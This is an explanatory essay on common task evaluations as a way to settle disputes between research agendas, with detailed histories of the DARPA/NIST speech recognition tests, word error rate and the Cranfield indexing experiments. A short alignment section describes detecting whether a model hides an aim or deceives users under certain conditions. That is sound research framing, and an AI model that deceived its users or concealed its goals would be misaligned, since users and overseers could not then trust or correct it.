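# Common task evaluations as a way to settle disputes between research agendas, from speech recognition to AI alignment

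## What a common task evaluation is, and what it means to settle a dispute

A common task evaluation is a test in which competing research groups attempt the same task on the same data, and an organiser, usually a neutral party, scores them all by the same rule. The organiser sets the task in advance, withholds the data used for scoring, and publishes the scores. Researchers also use the terms shared task, evaluation campaign and common task framework. The practice is routine in natural language processing (NLP), the computing field that deals with human language. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counted 67 of these contests at three major conferences in 2020.

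The modern form dates from the mid-1980s, when Charles Wayne, at the US defence research agency DARPA, restarted American funding for speech and language research by putting evaluation first (Church and Hestness, 2019, *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*). Funders had grown wary by then. John Pierce, who had managed the teams that invented the transistor, had accused the field of living on glamour and deceit and of producing no sure knowledge. Mark Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, presents the design as an answer to Pierce. AI safety researchers now have their own long-running disputes over method, and some have begun to hold common tasks too.

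### The parts, and what each guards against

Suppose five laboratories each believe they have the best way to transcribe recorded telephone calls. Left alone, each will choose its own test recordings and count mistakes in its own way, so all five may honestly report that they are ahead.

A common task evaluation starts with a written task definition. In the American programmes, the organisers wrote it in consultation with the researchers and published it with an evaluation plan before doing anything else. This stops a group from deciding afterwards what it had been trying to do.

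The next element is shared training data, the examples from which every group builds its system, in this case recordings with correct transcripts. Sharing them helps prevent a laboratory from winning because it owned better recordings, though a large company can still bring more computers, more staff and extra data of its own, which Parra Escartín and colleagues list among the standing risks of shared tasks. Shared data also make comparison possible. Before a 1993 US programme created a common set of photographs for face recognition, few algorithms had reported results on the same images, and nobody could make an informed comparison, according to a government account quoted in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021).

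The metric is the rule that turns a system's output into a score. It guards against judging systems by impression, where the most persuasive demonstration wins. In the programmes Liberman describes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. Few had foreseen that researchers who had objected to two tests a year would then use it to test themselves every hour.

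A metric needs ground truth, meaning the answer that the scorer treats as correct. For a telephone call, a careful human transcript is enough. Anyone can check a forecast of next year's unemployment by waiting a year. But the scorer has no correct answer for how much of the change a new training scheme caused, because no one can observe the same country over the same year without the scheme. *Statistical modeling* (2020) concludes that a common task about causes works only if the parties first agree on additional assumptions.

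A common task evaluation also has a held-out test set, which is data that competitors do not see before the scoring. Withholding this data prevents them from memorising the answers or selecting a lucky result. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained one small neural network 1,000 times to fit a noisy curve, changing only the random numbers from which training started. The training data covered the stretch from 20 to 40 on the horizontal axis, and the test ran from 0 to 50, so the network had to extrapolate. All the runs fitted the training data about equally well. On the test, the typical size of the error (the root mean square) ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A group that can see the test data could retrain the network until the error is about 29 and accurately report that figure alone.

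Organisers vary in how strictly they hide the data. At TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference for search systems, NIST supplies documents and questions, and participants run their own software and send back ranked lists of documents. In a sequestered evaluation, competitors hand over their software, and the organiser runs it on data the competitors never see.

The neutral scorer guards against a conflict of interest. Organisers know the test data better than anyone, and in some shared tasks they also compete. Parra Escartín and colleagues ask for more openness about such conflicts, though they do not allege that anyone has cheated this way. Kutz and colleagues propose contests in science and engineering in which they give the test data only to an outside body, Sage Bionetworks.

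Last, the groups compare their methods in public. In the American programmes, participants had to reveal how their systems worked, to the sponsor and to one another, when the results came out. Without this, a contest shows which system won but not why. This safeguard is less reliable than the others. Parra Escartín and colleagues describe vague write-ups, unreported failures and teams that withdraw when they expect to rank low. The evidence that teams withdraw for this reason is thin, though. Of the 167 people in their survey who knew what a shared task was, five had thought of entering and then pulled out. They cited workload, poor documentation and unfinished systems, though people may be reluctant to admit that they feared a bad score.

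All of this guards against bias, luck and concealment, but it doesn't ensure that the task was worth setting. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure, and a fair contest can have very little of it. A laboratory's system might transcribe clean telephone recordings better than all its rivals and still be useless in a noisy kitchen. Raji and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl, who know of no simple test for whether a benchmark (a dataset and metric that a community has adopted for comparing methods) is valid in this sense.

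### Product tests, replications and leaderboards

A product test helps a buyer choose between finished goods. Computing benchmarks began as product tests in the 1960s, when customers used them to decide which machine to buy, and only later did researchers use them to evaluate algorithms. A common task compares ideas at a stage when the systems that implement them may be crude. TREC's organisers put this difference in a contract. To keep the conferences "pre-competitive", TREC forbids participants to advertise with their results and may exclude those who do. Participants must also state the limitations of the test conditions in scientific publications.

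A common task evaluation also differs from replication, in which someone repeats one group's experiment to see whether the finding holds. A common task ranks several methods on new data without requiring anyone to repeat another group's work. The ranking can therefore be trustworthy even when the winners describe their software too vaguely for outsiders to rebuild it.

A common task evaluation runs in rounds, with a deadline and preferably with new data. Yvette Graham, writing for the OECD, describes how the organisers of translation contests collect fresh documents online for the test and have large numbers of people rate the output blind. A leaderboard that anyone can enter at any time looks most like a common task evaluation, and people often treat the two as the same. But a leaderboard that accepts unlimited entries and displays the top score rewards repeated guessing, even when the answers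 stay secret. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a program that guesses at random will score 50% on average, give or take about 1.6 points. If someone submits 100 such programs, the best of them will usually score around 54%.

There are also intermediate forms, such as the one Kutz and colleagues want, which is a permanent leaderboard but with hidden test data, an outside referee and a link to the code behind every score. The tone of the event matters as well as its rules. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) notes that TREC's coordinators call it a conference and avoid calling it a competition, although scores are central to it.

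### Performance, goals and prospects

A research agenda is a group's shared view of which problem matters, which methods will solve it and what counts as progress. Two groups with rival agendas can disagree on several of these points at once, and a common task is more relevant to some of these disagreements than to others.

They may disagree about performance, meaning which method does better at a goal they both accept. The common task was made for this kind of disagreement. For example, two neighbours who argue about which road to the airport is quicker can set off at the same time, one by each road, and repeat the test on a few other days.

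They may also disagree about the goal. For example, one partner in a couple may want to rest on holiday while the other wants to see cathedrals. Measuring hotels won't settle their disagreement, because they would score the same hotel differently. A common task doesn't settle this kind of disagreement either, because whoever defines the task has already chosen the goal.

The remaining kind of dispute is about which method will do better in the long run. Someone who types quickly with two fingers will get slower on switching to all ten, and may stay slower for weeks. A speed test on the third day would correctly show that they are slower with ten fingers, but going back to two because of that result would be a mistake. Kutz and colleagues concede this point about their own scheme, writing that a new concept can hardly compete at once with one that has had two decades of development.

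Repeated rounds help here, within limits. Liberman reports that, in general experience, error rates on a common task fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off. Suppose two methods followed that pattern. The established one starts with an error rate of 20% and cuts it by 5% a year, while the newcomer starts at 30% and cuts it by 15% a year. The newcomer would lose the first rounds and take the lead in the fourth year. But the levelling-off point depends on the task and the data, and nobody knows it beforehand. The newcomer might stall at 18% and never take the lead. A series of scores narrows the disagreement about prospects but still leaves room for judgement, usually by whoever funds the work in the meantime.

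The philosopher Dascal, in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, sorts scientific disagreements along related lines. Some come from a mistake that an accepted procedure, such as a proof or a repeated experiment, can correct. Some come from attitudes and preferences, for which there is no accepted procedure. Most of the interesting ones lie in between. They begin with a definite problem and spread until the parties are also arguing about how to decide such questions. In these terms, the organiser of a common task tries to narrow a disagreement of this third kind to one that a procedure can correct, by getting the parties to accept the procedure before they know the result. If they never accepted it, the organiser is only an umpire, who, Dascal observes, can end a disagreement for practical purposes without changing the parties' attitudes.

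### Resolved, displaced or moved

The word "settled" is therefore too coarse. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp points out in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) that a controversy may end in a final resolution, or may end without reaching either resolution or truth. For common tasks, three outcomes are useful to distinguish.

We count a dispute as settled when the losing side accepts the result. If two neighbours disagree about which road is faster and time both, the dispute is settled when the one who chose the slower road admits it and takes the other next time. Everyone involved could still be wrong, but agreement is the most a test can achieve in a dispute.

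A dispute is displaced when the field stops asking the question behind it. Continental drift is an example from outside computing. Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined, partly to explain why similar forms of life occur on continents now far apart. About sixty years later, almost all geologists had adopted a modified version of the theory because of evidence from magnetism in rocks. Dascal notes that the original puzzle about the distribution of life remained unsolved. The dispute over drift was resolved, but a question that had helped start it was displaced.

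A dispute has moved when it becomes a dispute about the metric. For example, many translation researchers tune their systems to an automatic score called BLEU, which critics say is a misleading guide to quality. People who once argued about how to translate by machine can then argue about how to score the translations.

A displaced dispute can look like a resolved one because the argument stops in both cases. The losing side may have changed their minds or just lost their grants. It is evidence of resolution if they say they were persuaded, or if they switch to the winning method when they were free to continue with the old one.

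### AI alignment, and two ways to study a model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model's output is satisfactory. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, nobody can read the program to find out what the model will do in a new situation. AI alignment is the research field that tries to make such systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations that no one tested. Part of the work is detecting whether a model has an unwanted tendency, such as deceiving its users under certain conditions.

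Investigators can do this in two ways. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so investigators ask questions or set up situations and read the responses. A white-box method uses the model's weights or its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Most of it is white-box work, but white-box work can also use the weights without explaining anything, for example by training the model further and watching how its answers change.

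Supporters of interpretability and of black-box methods disagree about which approach deserves the effort, and their dispute is partly about performance, partly about goals and partly about prospects. It also shares the difficulty of the unemployment example. Speech recognition can be scored against a transcript of the telephone call, but there is usually no answer sheet for whether a model has a hidden aim, unless someone put the aim there on purpose. The question is whether common task evaluations can settle disputes like this one, as they settled some in speech recognition, document search and machine translation, and whether the dispute would then be resolved, displaced or moved.

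## Speech recognition: the record of the DARPA and NIST programmes

Speech recognition was the first field that Charles Wayne's programme reorganised, and its extensive record includes test plans, published scores and recollections. Many who wrote the recollections had been on the winning side, so it helps to check their accounts against the older documents.

### Pierce's two attacks

In 1963, three American agencies that had paid for about a decade of machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) stated that no computer had yet translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect" of being produced. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown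 University still needed people to correct the output, and the corrected text cost more than an ordinary human translation and took slightly longer to produce. The committee also cited a test in which people who read uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics documents were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

The committee also found that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, whether a person or a machine had made it. An agency that paid for a translation project therefore could not easily tell whether the project was improving.

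Pierce still recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The Academy's officials had asked him for this statement because they feared that the report alone would end that research too. Funders nevertheless took the report as a reason to cut machine translation. According to Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, American funding for it went to zero for more than twenty years. The decline took a little time, since Nelson (1967), in *Science*, still listed projects at two universities and the CIA.

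Pierce was much ruder about speech recognition. "Whither Speech Recognition?", his 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, compared most of the field's researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment".

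*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises Pierce's argument, which was also scientific. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because people understand speech largely by guessing what the speaker is likely to mean. He concluded that a machine could type out general speech only if it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

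That argument was too strong, since people can evidently learn a great deal from the sound alone. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) reviewed experiments in which listeners could not use meaning to guess what they heard. In one, published by Bell Laboratories researchers in 1929, trained listeners in a quiet room misheard only 2% of nonsense syllables. Pierce's complaint about method was harder to answer, because when a system failed, researchers often could not tell which part was at fault.

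Furui writes that the letter led Bell Laboratories to halt its own speech recognition research. Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it a few years later.

### The speech understanding programme of 1971–76

Meanwhile, DARPA turned to artificial intelligence. In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year programme with numerical targets, which Reddy lists in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. A system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a grammar restricted to one task. It should get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time, within a stated limit on computing power.

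Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the speech recognition system Harpy and first demonstrated it in September 1976. Harpy handled spoken requests to a document collection with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It got the meaning wrong 5% of the time and ran about ten times faster than the target required. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. The programme's steering committee also claimed success. In *Speech understanding systems* (1977), it gave Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91%, with five speakers.

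In Liberman's different account, the programme ran from 1972 to 1975, people viewed it as a failure, and DARPA cut off the funding after three years. His dates are hard to reconcile with the older documents, since both Reddy and the steering committee describe a five-year effort and Harpy appeared only in 1976. His verdict is easier to defend, because he judges the programme by its ambition to understand speech "with something of the facility of a native speaker", while Reddy judges it by the 1971 specification.

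Harpy met the specification partly because it was allowed to restrict what people could say. Its builders stored every permitted sentence as a path through a network, and the system could not correctly recognise a request phrased any other way. Harpy also did best with speakers whose voices it had been tuned to. In a test on strings of spoken digits, it got 2% of words wrong when tuned to the speaker, 7% when it used one general set of sound patterns for 20 speakers, and up to 11% over the telephone.

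The programme had shared targets but no common task, because each laboratory chose its own application and grammar. Dennis Klatt's *Review of the ARPA speech understanding project* (1977) reported that the Harpy system understood 95% of its test sentences and a system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) understood 44%. But BBN's grammar allowed an average of 196 words at each point in a sentence, while Harpy's allowed 33, so nobody could tell from these scores which laboratory had the better method.

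### Wayne's design and the first tests

According to Liberman, speech recognition then received no American research funding until 1986. Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, used a fixed metric, shared data and a neutral scorer to answer Pierce's charge of deceit. He also required participants to disclose their methods, which answered the charge that nobody learned anything. Church (2017) writes in *Emerging trends* that no other sort of programme could have found funding in America at the time. So the common task helped persuade doubtful managers to fund research, in addition to being a way to conduct it.

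Neither side liked common task evaluation much at first. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce thought the project was impossible and that measurement would not change that. Researchers complained that it was like going back to first grade, where someone tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over.

David Pallett ran the tests at the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988. In a 1985 paper that Liberman quotes, Pallett wrote that nobody could yet specify a definitive test of a speech recogniser. He thought tests on shared recordings with documented procedures would still give useful comparisons, but would have "limited" power to predict how a system would do elsewhere.

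The first test, in March 1987, used the Resource Management corpus, a set of recordings of people reading questions to a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea". *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) shows how improvised it was. Only CMU and BBN competed. The planners had intended to use 1,200 test recordings for each type of system, but cut this to 100 because processing took so long. When visitors read sentences aloud to the machines, only three to five could be processed in half an hour.

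Several of the safeguards were also missing. Each laboratory could score itself with its own software. At the word level, it had to report only the percentage of spoken words its system recognised, so a system could add words nobody had said without lowering that figure. The test data was only partly held out. The laboratories had not heard the test recordings, but both had the full list of 2,200 sentences, written by BBN, from which all the test sentences came. In some cases they had fitted their grammars to this list.

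Pallett also barred the laboratories from tuning their systems by running them repeatedly on the test material. He allowed exceptions for comparing grammars, training strategies and architectures, but conceded that the exceptions were broad enough to limit later use of the same recordings.

The procedure soon became stricter. Pallett's progress report from early 1989 lists four rounds of tests and a uniform scoring program. By then SRI and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were competing with BBN and CMU, and Pallett expected two more groups to join. One was from Bell Laboratories, where speech recognition research had stopped after Pierce's letter. Liberman's description of the design, in which NIST's scoring software was available from the start, fits these later rounds better than the first.

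### Word error rate

The metric that the field settled on is word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript that a person has made and counts three kinds of mistake. A substitution (S) is a wrong word, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a doctor says "do not give the patient more than fifty milligrams tonight", which has ten words. One system writes "do not give a patient more than fifty milligrams tonight". It makes one substitution, so its word error rate is 1/10, or 10%. Another system writes "do not give the patient more than fifteen milligrams tonight". It also makes one substitution and scores 10%, but a nurse who relied on it could give the wrong dose. A third system that dropped the word "not" would also score 10%.

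The measure can also score a harmless transcript as worse than a dangerous one. A typist who wrote "don't give the patient over fifty milligrams tonight" would have kept the meaning, but the scoring program would count two substitutions ("don't" for "do" and "over" for "more") and two deletions ("not" and "than"), an error rate of 40%.

Scoring also requires rules for what counts as a word. Under Pallett's 1987 rules, "Hong Kong" was one word, "Bering Strait" was two, "it's" was one, and the year 1987 was three. Other rules are needed to align the system's output with what the speaker said. In *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, Fisher and Fiscus give the example of a speaker who says "the best of times" and a system that writes "the test times". The usual reading is that the system replaced "best" with "test" and dropped "of", but a program could equally pair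 "test" with "of" and count "best" as missing, which also gives two errors. NIST's program looked for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, with 4 points for a substitution and 3 for an insertion or a deletion, so that it would count a wrong word as one substitution rather than a deletion plus an insertion.

Fisher and Fiscus, who both worked at NIST, wanted the alignment program to consider how similar the words sounded. They showed 13 experts pairs of alignments without saying which method had produced which, and every expert preferred the sound-based version overall. This was a small argument about the metric, since the choice of method mostly affected the diagnosis of errors and had little effect on the ranking of systems.

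### Hand-built knowledge and statistics

Speech recognition researchers long disagreed about where a machine's knowledge of language should come from. One camp wanted experts to write it down. Hearsay-I, which Reddy's group demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and each made guesses that the others could reject. In a version that recognised spoken chess moves, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense.

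The other camp wanted the machine to estimate probabilities from recordings. Its main tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats a spoken word as a chain of steps that correspond roughly to the successive parts of its sounds. At each step the speaker may linger, as when drawing out a vowel, or move on to the next. Each step tends to produce certain acoustic measurements. The steps are "hidden" because the computer receives only the measurements and has to infer the steps. A training program sets all the probabilities from transcribed speech, so nobody has to write a rule for how a vowel changes before an "r".

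To transcribe a recording A, the system looks for the word sequence W that makes this product as large as possible:

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is how probable the sounds are if the speaker said those words. The second is how probable the words are regardless of the sounds, which the system estimates from large amounts of text. Suppose someone says "are there fourteen ships at sea" and the sound fits "chips" slightly better than "ships", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In naval text, "ships" follows "fourteen" far more often than "chips" does, say with probability 0.02 against 0.001. The products are 0.008 for "ships" and 0.0006 for "chips", so the system correctly writes "ships". Pierce thought this kind of guessing would require a native speaker's intelligence, but systems turned out to do a good deal of it using simple counts of neighbouring words.

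Reddy's own group had tried both approaches well before Wayne's programme. In 1974 James Baker demonstrated Dragon, which used a Markov model. Over a range of tasks Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but it ran five to ten times slower. For Harpy, the group kept Dragon's single network, which held all the knowledge in one structure, but dropped its transition probabilities. Meanwhile a group at IBM developed the statistical approach further. Its leader, Fred Jelinek, is supposed to have joked that the recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, trace the joke to the group's practice of letting the machine learn everything from data.

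The winning method spread through the common tasks but did not originate in them. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009) call statistical methods, especially hidden Markov models, the field's most significant paradigm shift, and they date it to the early 1970s. Pallett's 1987 rules already mention hidden Markov models among the techniques that laboratories might want to vary. The tests spread the method by letting every group see the scores and hear how the leaders had got them.

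### From naval queries to telephone calls

After five years, the limits of the Resource Management task had become "painfully obvious", Doddington wrote in *CSR Corpus Development*. The language was artificial, speakers read it aloud, and systems did not have to understand what it meant. DARPA first added a task in which people asked for airline information in their own words, but those recordings cost too much to collect in the amounts that statistical systems needed. The next large corpus therefore consisted mostly of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, because 50 million words of its text were already available and the sentences could serve as transcripts.

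The airline task continued, but dictation had more influence on the research, partly because dictation data was cheap. The programme of the 1970s had aimed to make machines understand speech. The later tests partly displaced the question of how machines should do that, and went a long way towards settling how they should transcribe speech.

The competitors also began to disagree about what the test should compare. Doddington chaired a committee of twelve, most of them from competing laboratories, that planned a trial evaluation for February 1992. Some members wanted each laboratory to train on any data it chose, because they considered finding more data a legitimate way to improve. Others wanted everyone to use the same training data, so that a better score would mean a better method. The committee could not agree and recommended several alternative conditions. Because there were so many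 combinations and so much computing to do, not every laboratory processed all of the test material.

Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between people given a topic such as credit cards, was even harder. Lippmann collected the lowest error rates published on each corpus by about 1996 and compared them with those of human listeners. In the table, perplexity is roughly the average number of words a system has to choose between at each point.

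| Test | Kind of speech | Perplexity | Best machine | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management, with a grammar | Read naval queries | 60 | about 4% | about 0.1% |
| Resource Management, no grammar | Read naval queries | 1,000 | 17% | 2% |
| *Wall Street Journal* and other business news | Read newspaper sentences | 45–160 | about 7% | about 1% |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 80–150 | 43% | 4% |

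Business news and Switchboard have similar perplexity in the table, so the words were about equally hard to predict in both. Yet the machines made about six times as many errors on Switchboard's telephone calls. The difficulty must have come mostly from the sound and from the way people talk when they are not reading, with false starts and half-finished phrases. Lippmann drew a similar conclusion and called for basic research on modelling the sounds themselves. He also warned that the table makes the machines look better than they were, because each figure comes from whichever system did best on that corpus, and a system tuned for one corpus usually did worse on the others.

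### What the scores decided

The scores gave strong evidence that statistical systems could transcribe read speech with a large vocabulary, which many informed people had doubted in 1985. They are weaker evidence about why error rates fell, because so much else was changing. Baker and colleagues credit several things, including cheaper computing, shared recordings, benchmark tests and DARPA's money. Computing power per dollar was doubling every 12 to 18 months, so researchers could finish in a day experiments that would once have been impractical. The Switchboard corpus grew from 2 hours of speech to 240, and systems for the business news task could draw on more than 300 million words of text. Baker and colleagues describe adding relevant training data as the simplest and best way to improve a system on a given task. A fall in the error rate from one year to the next therefore can't be credited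 to the method alone. Requiring everyone to use identical training data would have separated the effect of the method from that of the data, but this was the rule that Doddington's committee failed to agree on.

The format may also have favoured statistical methods. Liberman points out that when every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, the exercise becomes a kind of gambling game, which rewards statistics. Statistical methods also need as much data as possible, which makes shared data more valuable. A linguist's explanation of why listeners confuse two sounds would count only if it reduced errors. But the rules allowed systems full of hand-written knowledge, and such a system would have won if it had transcribed better.

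Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at the main computational linguistics conference were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were a decade later. The losing side may have accepted the result, or DARPA may have stopped paying for the alternative. Liberman reports that many research groups joined the evaluations without funding, which suggests that at least some joined because they found the exercise worthwhile. He is an advocate of the method, though, and gives no count.

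The statistical systems still used pronunciation dictionaries and measurements of sound modelled on human hearing, so the defeat was also less complete than Jelinek's joke implies. According to Baker and colleagues, one of the main advances was a way to combine several sources of knowledge in one probabilistic network. Linguistic knowledge remained useful when researchers used it to design a model's structure and estimated the model's parameters from data.

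### New ideas that raise the error rate

*Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, a 1996 paper by Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, argued that a really new idea will usually make a recogniser worse at first. The standard system has had years of tuning, and the new component has to work with parts designed around the old one. If reviewers and sponsors reject anything that raises the error rate, researchers will keep refining existing systems and may never reach a better design that requires a temporary increase in errors. The paper called for the field to tolerate such increases when there was good reason to think the idea promising. Bourlard and Morgan had a stake in this, since they had spent years combining neural networks with hidden Markov models.

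The following decade seemed to go roughly as they had feared. According to Liberman, error rates on Switchboard stalled at 20–30% around 2000. In 2009 Baker and colleagues, including Morgan, wrote that hidden Markov models still predominated after more than thirty years. But these models would also have predominated if they had simply been the best method available, so their persistence does not prove that the tests kept the field from moving to other methods.

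Neural networks later outperformed earlier systems on the same test. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu reported in *Conversational speech transcription using context-dependent deep neural networks* (2011) that a network with many layers cut the error rate on a standard Switchboard test from 27.4% to 18.5%. They kept the hidden Markov model and used the network to classify the sounds, the kind of combination Bourlard and Morgan had promoted. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) that they had reduced the error rate to about 6%, level with the professional transcribers they tested.

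Shared scores made it hard to dismiss neural networks when they were newcomers, which is a good reply to the charge of lock-in. Church and Liberman think shared benchmarks have been good for neural networks for this reason. They report colleagues as saying that, before evaluation was common, the community had no way to check whether the networks were a good idea.

The reply answers only part of the complaint, however. The test showed that neural networks were better once they could win, but it did little to support research on them during the years when they were losing. Church and Liberman credit researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun with continuing that research when it was out of fashion. It is unclear how much time the field lost, because deep networks need a lot of computing power and data, and they might have failed on the machines of 1996 however patient the sponsors had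 been. This case suggests that a sponsor who runs a common task should keep some money for work that is not yet competitive on it.

### A metric that outlasted the methods

When neural networks replaced the earlier method, the field kept word error rate as its metric, although researchers had known for some time that it could mislead. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is word error rate a good indicator for spoken language understanding accuracy*, compared a standard recogniser with one whose language model they had trained for understanding requests. The second recogniser had a word error rate 46% higher than the first but made up to 17% fewer mistakes in the details needed to act on a request, such as a city or a date. Baker and colleagues note that the most informative words in a sentence are often rare names or terms, which recognisers tend to replace confidently with common words that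 sound similar. Word error rate gives these errors the same weight as any other wrong word.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The researchers traced the gap mainly to the part of the systems that models sound, and suspected that the companies had trained it on too little speech from Black Americans.

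The early tests could hardly have revealed such a gap. For the part of the March 1987 test that used unfamiliar voices, Pallett balanced the ten speakers by region and matched the corpus's ratio of men to women. His list gives nine of them as white and has a question mark for the tenth. Koenecke and colleagues measured the disparity using word error rate, the metric the early tests already used, but the organisers of those tests had never asked for it to be reported separately by race.

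Word error rate is still the main way to rank speech systems. The best-known public ranking is the Open ASR Leaderboard (ASR is automatic speech recognition), hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 60 systems on 11 datasets, with separate rankings for long recordings and for languages other than English. A shared program first removes differences in spelling and punctuation, much as Pallett's rules did in 1987. The leaderboard then reports each system's average word error rate and speed. In 2025 the most accurate English systems combined a network that processes sound with a large language model that writes the text, but simpler designs were much faster.

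Unlike Pallett's tests, the leaderboard has no deadline, and its English test sets were public in 2025, so developers could see the answers before they entered their systems. Anyone choosing a system for a hospital would still have to test it separately for errors such as "fifteen" for "fifty", because that mistake counts no more in the average word error rate than writing "a" for "the".

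## Information retrieval: experiments on the tests themselves

The organisers of speech tests could mostly trust their reference transcripts, but information retrieval, the field that builds search systems, has no equivalent. Its researchers score a system by whether the documents it returns are relevant to a question, and people disagree about relevance. So researchers have run experiments on their own tests for about sixty years, for example by replacing the people who judge relevance or by looking for documents that those people never saw.

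### Librarians and plain words

The first big quarrel was about library catalogues. After the Second World War, governments released large numbers of secret scientific reports, and librarians had to make them findable. They usually used a controlled indexing language, which meant that an indexer read each document and assigned it headings from an approved list, so that reports on "aircraft" and "aeroplanes" got the same heading. In the early 1950s Mortimer Taube, an American government librarian, analysed 40,000 subject headings and found that they were combinations of only about 7,000 words. He proposed indexing documents by single words and letting searchers combine them. Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, recalls that many librarians thought such methods degraded their profession, and that neither side had firm data.

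In an early attempt to get data, two groups each indexed about 15,000 documents in their own way, ran the same searches, and met to compare results. After two days they were still arguing about what the first question meant.

Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, concluded that someone independent should run the test. His first large experiment compared four indexing systems on 18,000 aeronautics papers with 1,200 questions. Each question came from one paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. All four systems succeeded 74–82% of the time, with Taube's slightly ahead. Human error caused most of the failures, and only about one in twenty involved the indexing system. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago reasonably objected that the questions came from the documents the searchers had to find, since someone who writes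 a question with the answer in front of them tends to borrow its words.

### Cranfield 2

For the next experiment, Cleverdon asked the researchers behind about 200 recent papers to write down the question their paper addressed and to rate how relevant each work they had cited was to that question. The cited works became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students spent three months checking these documents against 279 questions. When a document looked relevant, they sent it to the researcher who had written the question for a final decision. The aim was a complete list of relevant documents for every question.

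The experiment compared 29 indexing languages. Eight used single words, fifteen used concepts (short phrases, such as "swept wing" instead of "swept" and "wing"), and six used terms from an engineering thesaurus. Cleverdon's team started from the plain words of the documents and added devices that everyone expected to help, such as merging synonyms or replacing narrow terms with broader ones. They ranked the languages by normalised recall, which is higher when relevant documents come nearer the top of the list.

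| Indexing language | Normalised recall |
|---|---|
| Single words, with word forms merged ("wing", "wings") | 65.8 |
| Single words, with synonyms merged | 65.2 |
| Single words exactly as in the documents | 65.0 |
| Concepts, best version | 63.1 |
| Thesaurus terms, best version | 61.8 |
| Concepts exactly as in the documents | 44.6 |

Plain words did better than every version of the thesaurus, and almost nothing improved on them. Cleverdon writes that neither he nor anyone else had thought this remotely possible. In *Factors determining the performance of indexing systems. Volume 2, Test results*, Cleverdon and Keen (1966) claimed the results only for this test, though they doubted that aeronautics was a unique subject. The best versions of the three kinds of indexing language were only four points apart, so the experiment gave better evidence that elaborate indexing was unnecessary than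 that it was harmful.

Swanson objected again, arguing that the way Cleverdon had obtained the relevance decisions had influenced the results. Cleverdon replied that two further studies, one by Gerard Salton at Cornell University and one at Cranfield, had used completely new relevance decisions and the comparisons had come out the same. This is a good answer to the charge that the judges were biased, but new judges don't change the wording of the questions. The researchers who wrote the questions used the vocabulary of their own specialty, which the papers they cited presumably shared, and this could have helped a method that matches words.

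Later evidence, however, supported Cranfield 2. Sparck Jones's *Retrieval system tests 1958-1978* reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that artificial indexing languages did not perform strikingly better than natural language. Salton's *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) found no support for the view that human analysis of documents gave better results than comparable automatic systems. But Cleverdon complained in 1991 that people were still producing thesauri on every possible subject. Cranfield 2 therefore settled the dispute for some of the researchers who built automatic systems, but not for many librarians. Their doubts were understandable, because Cleverdon had deliberately excluded the working conditions and costs of a real library from the experiment.

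### How TREC builds a test

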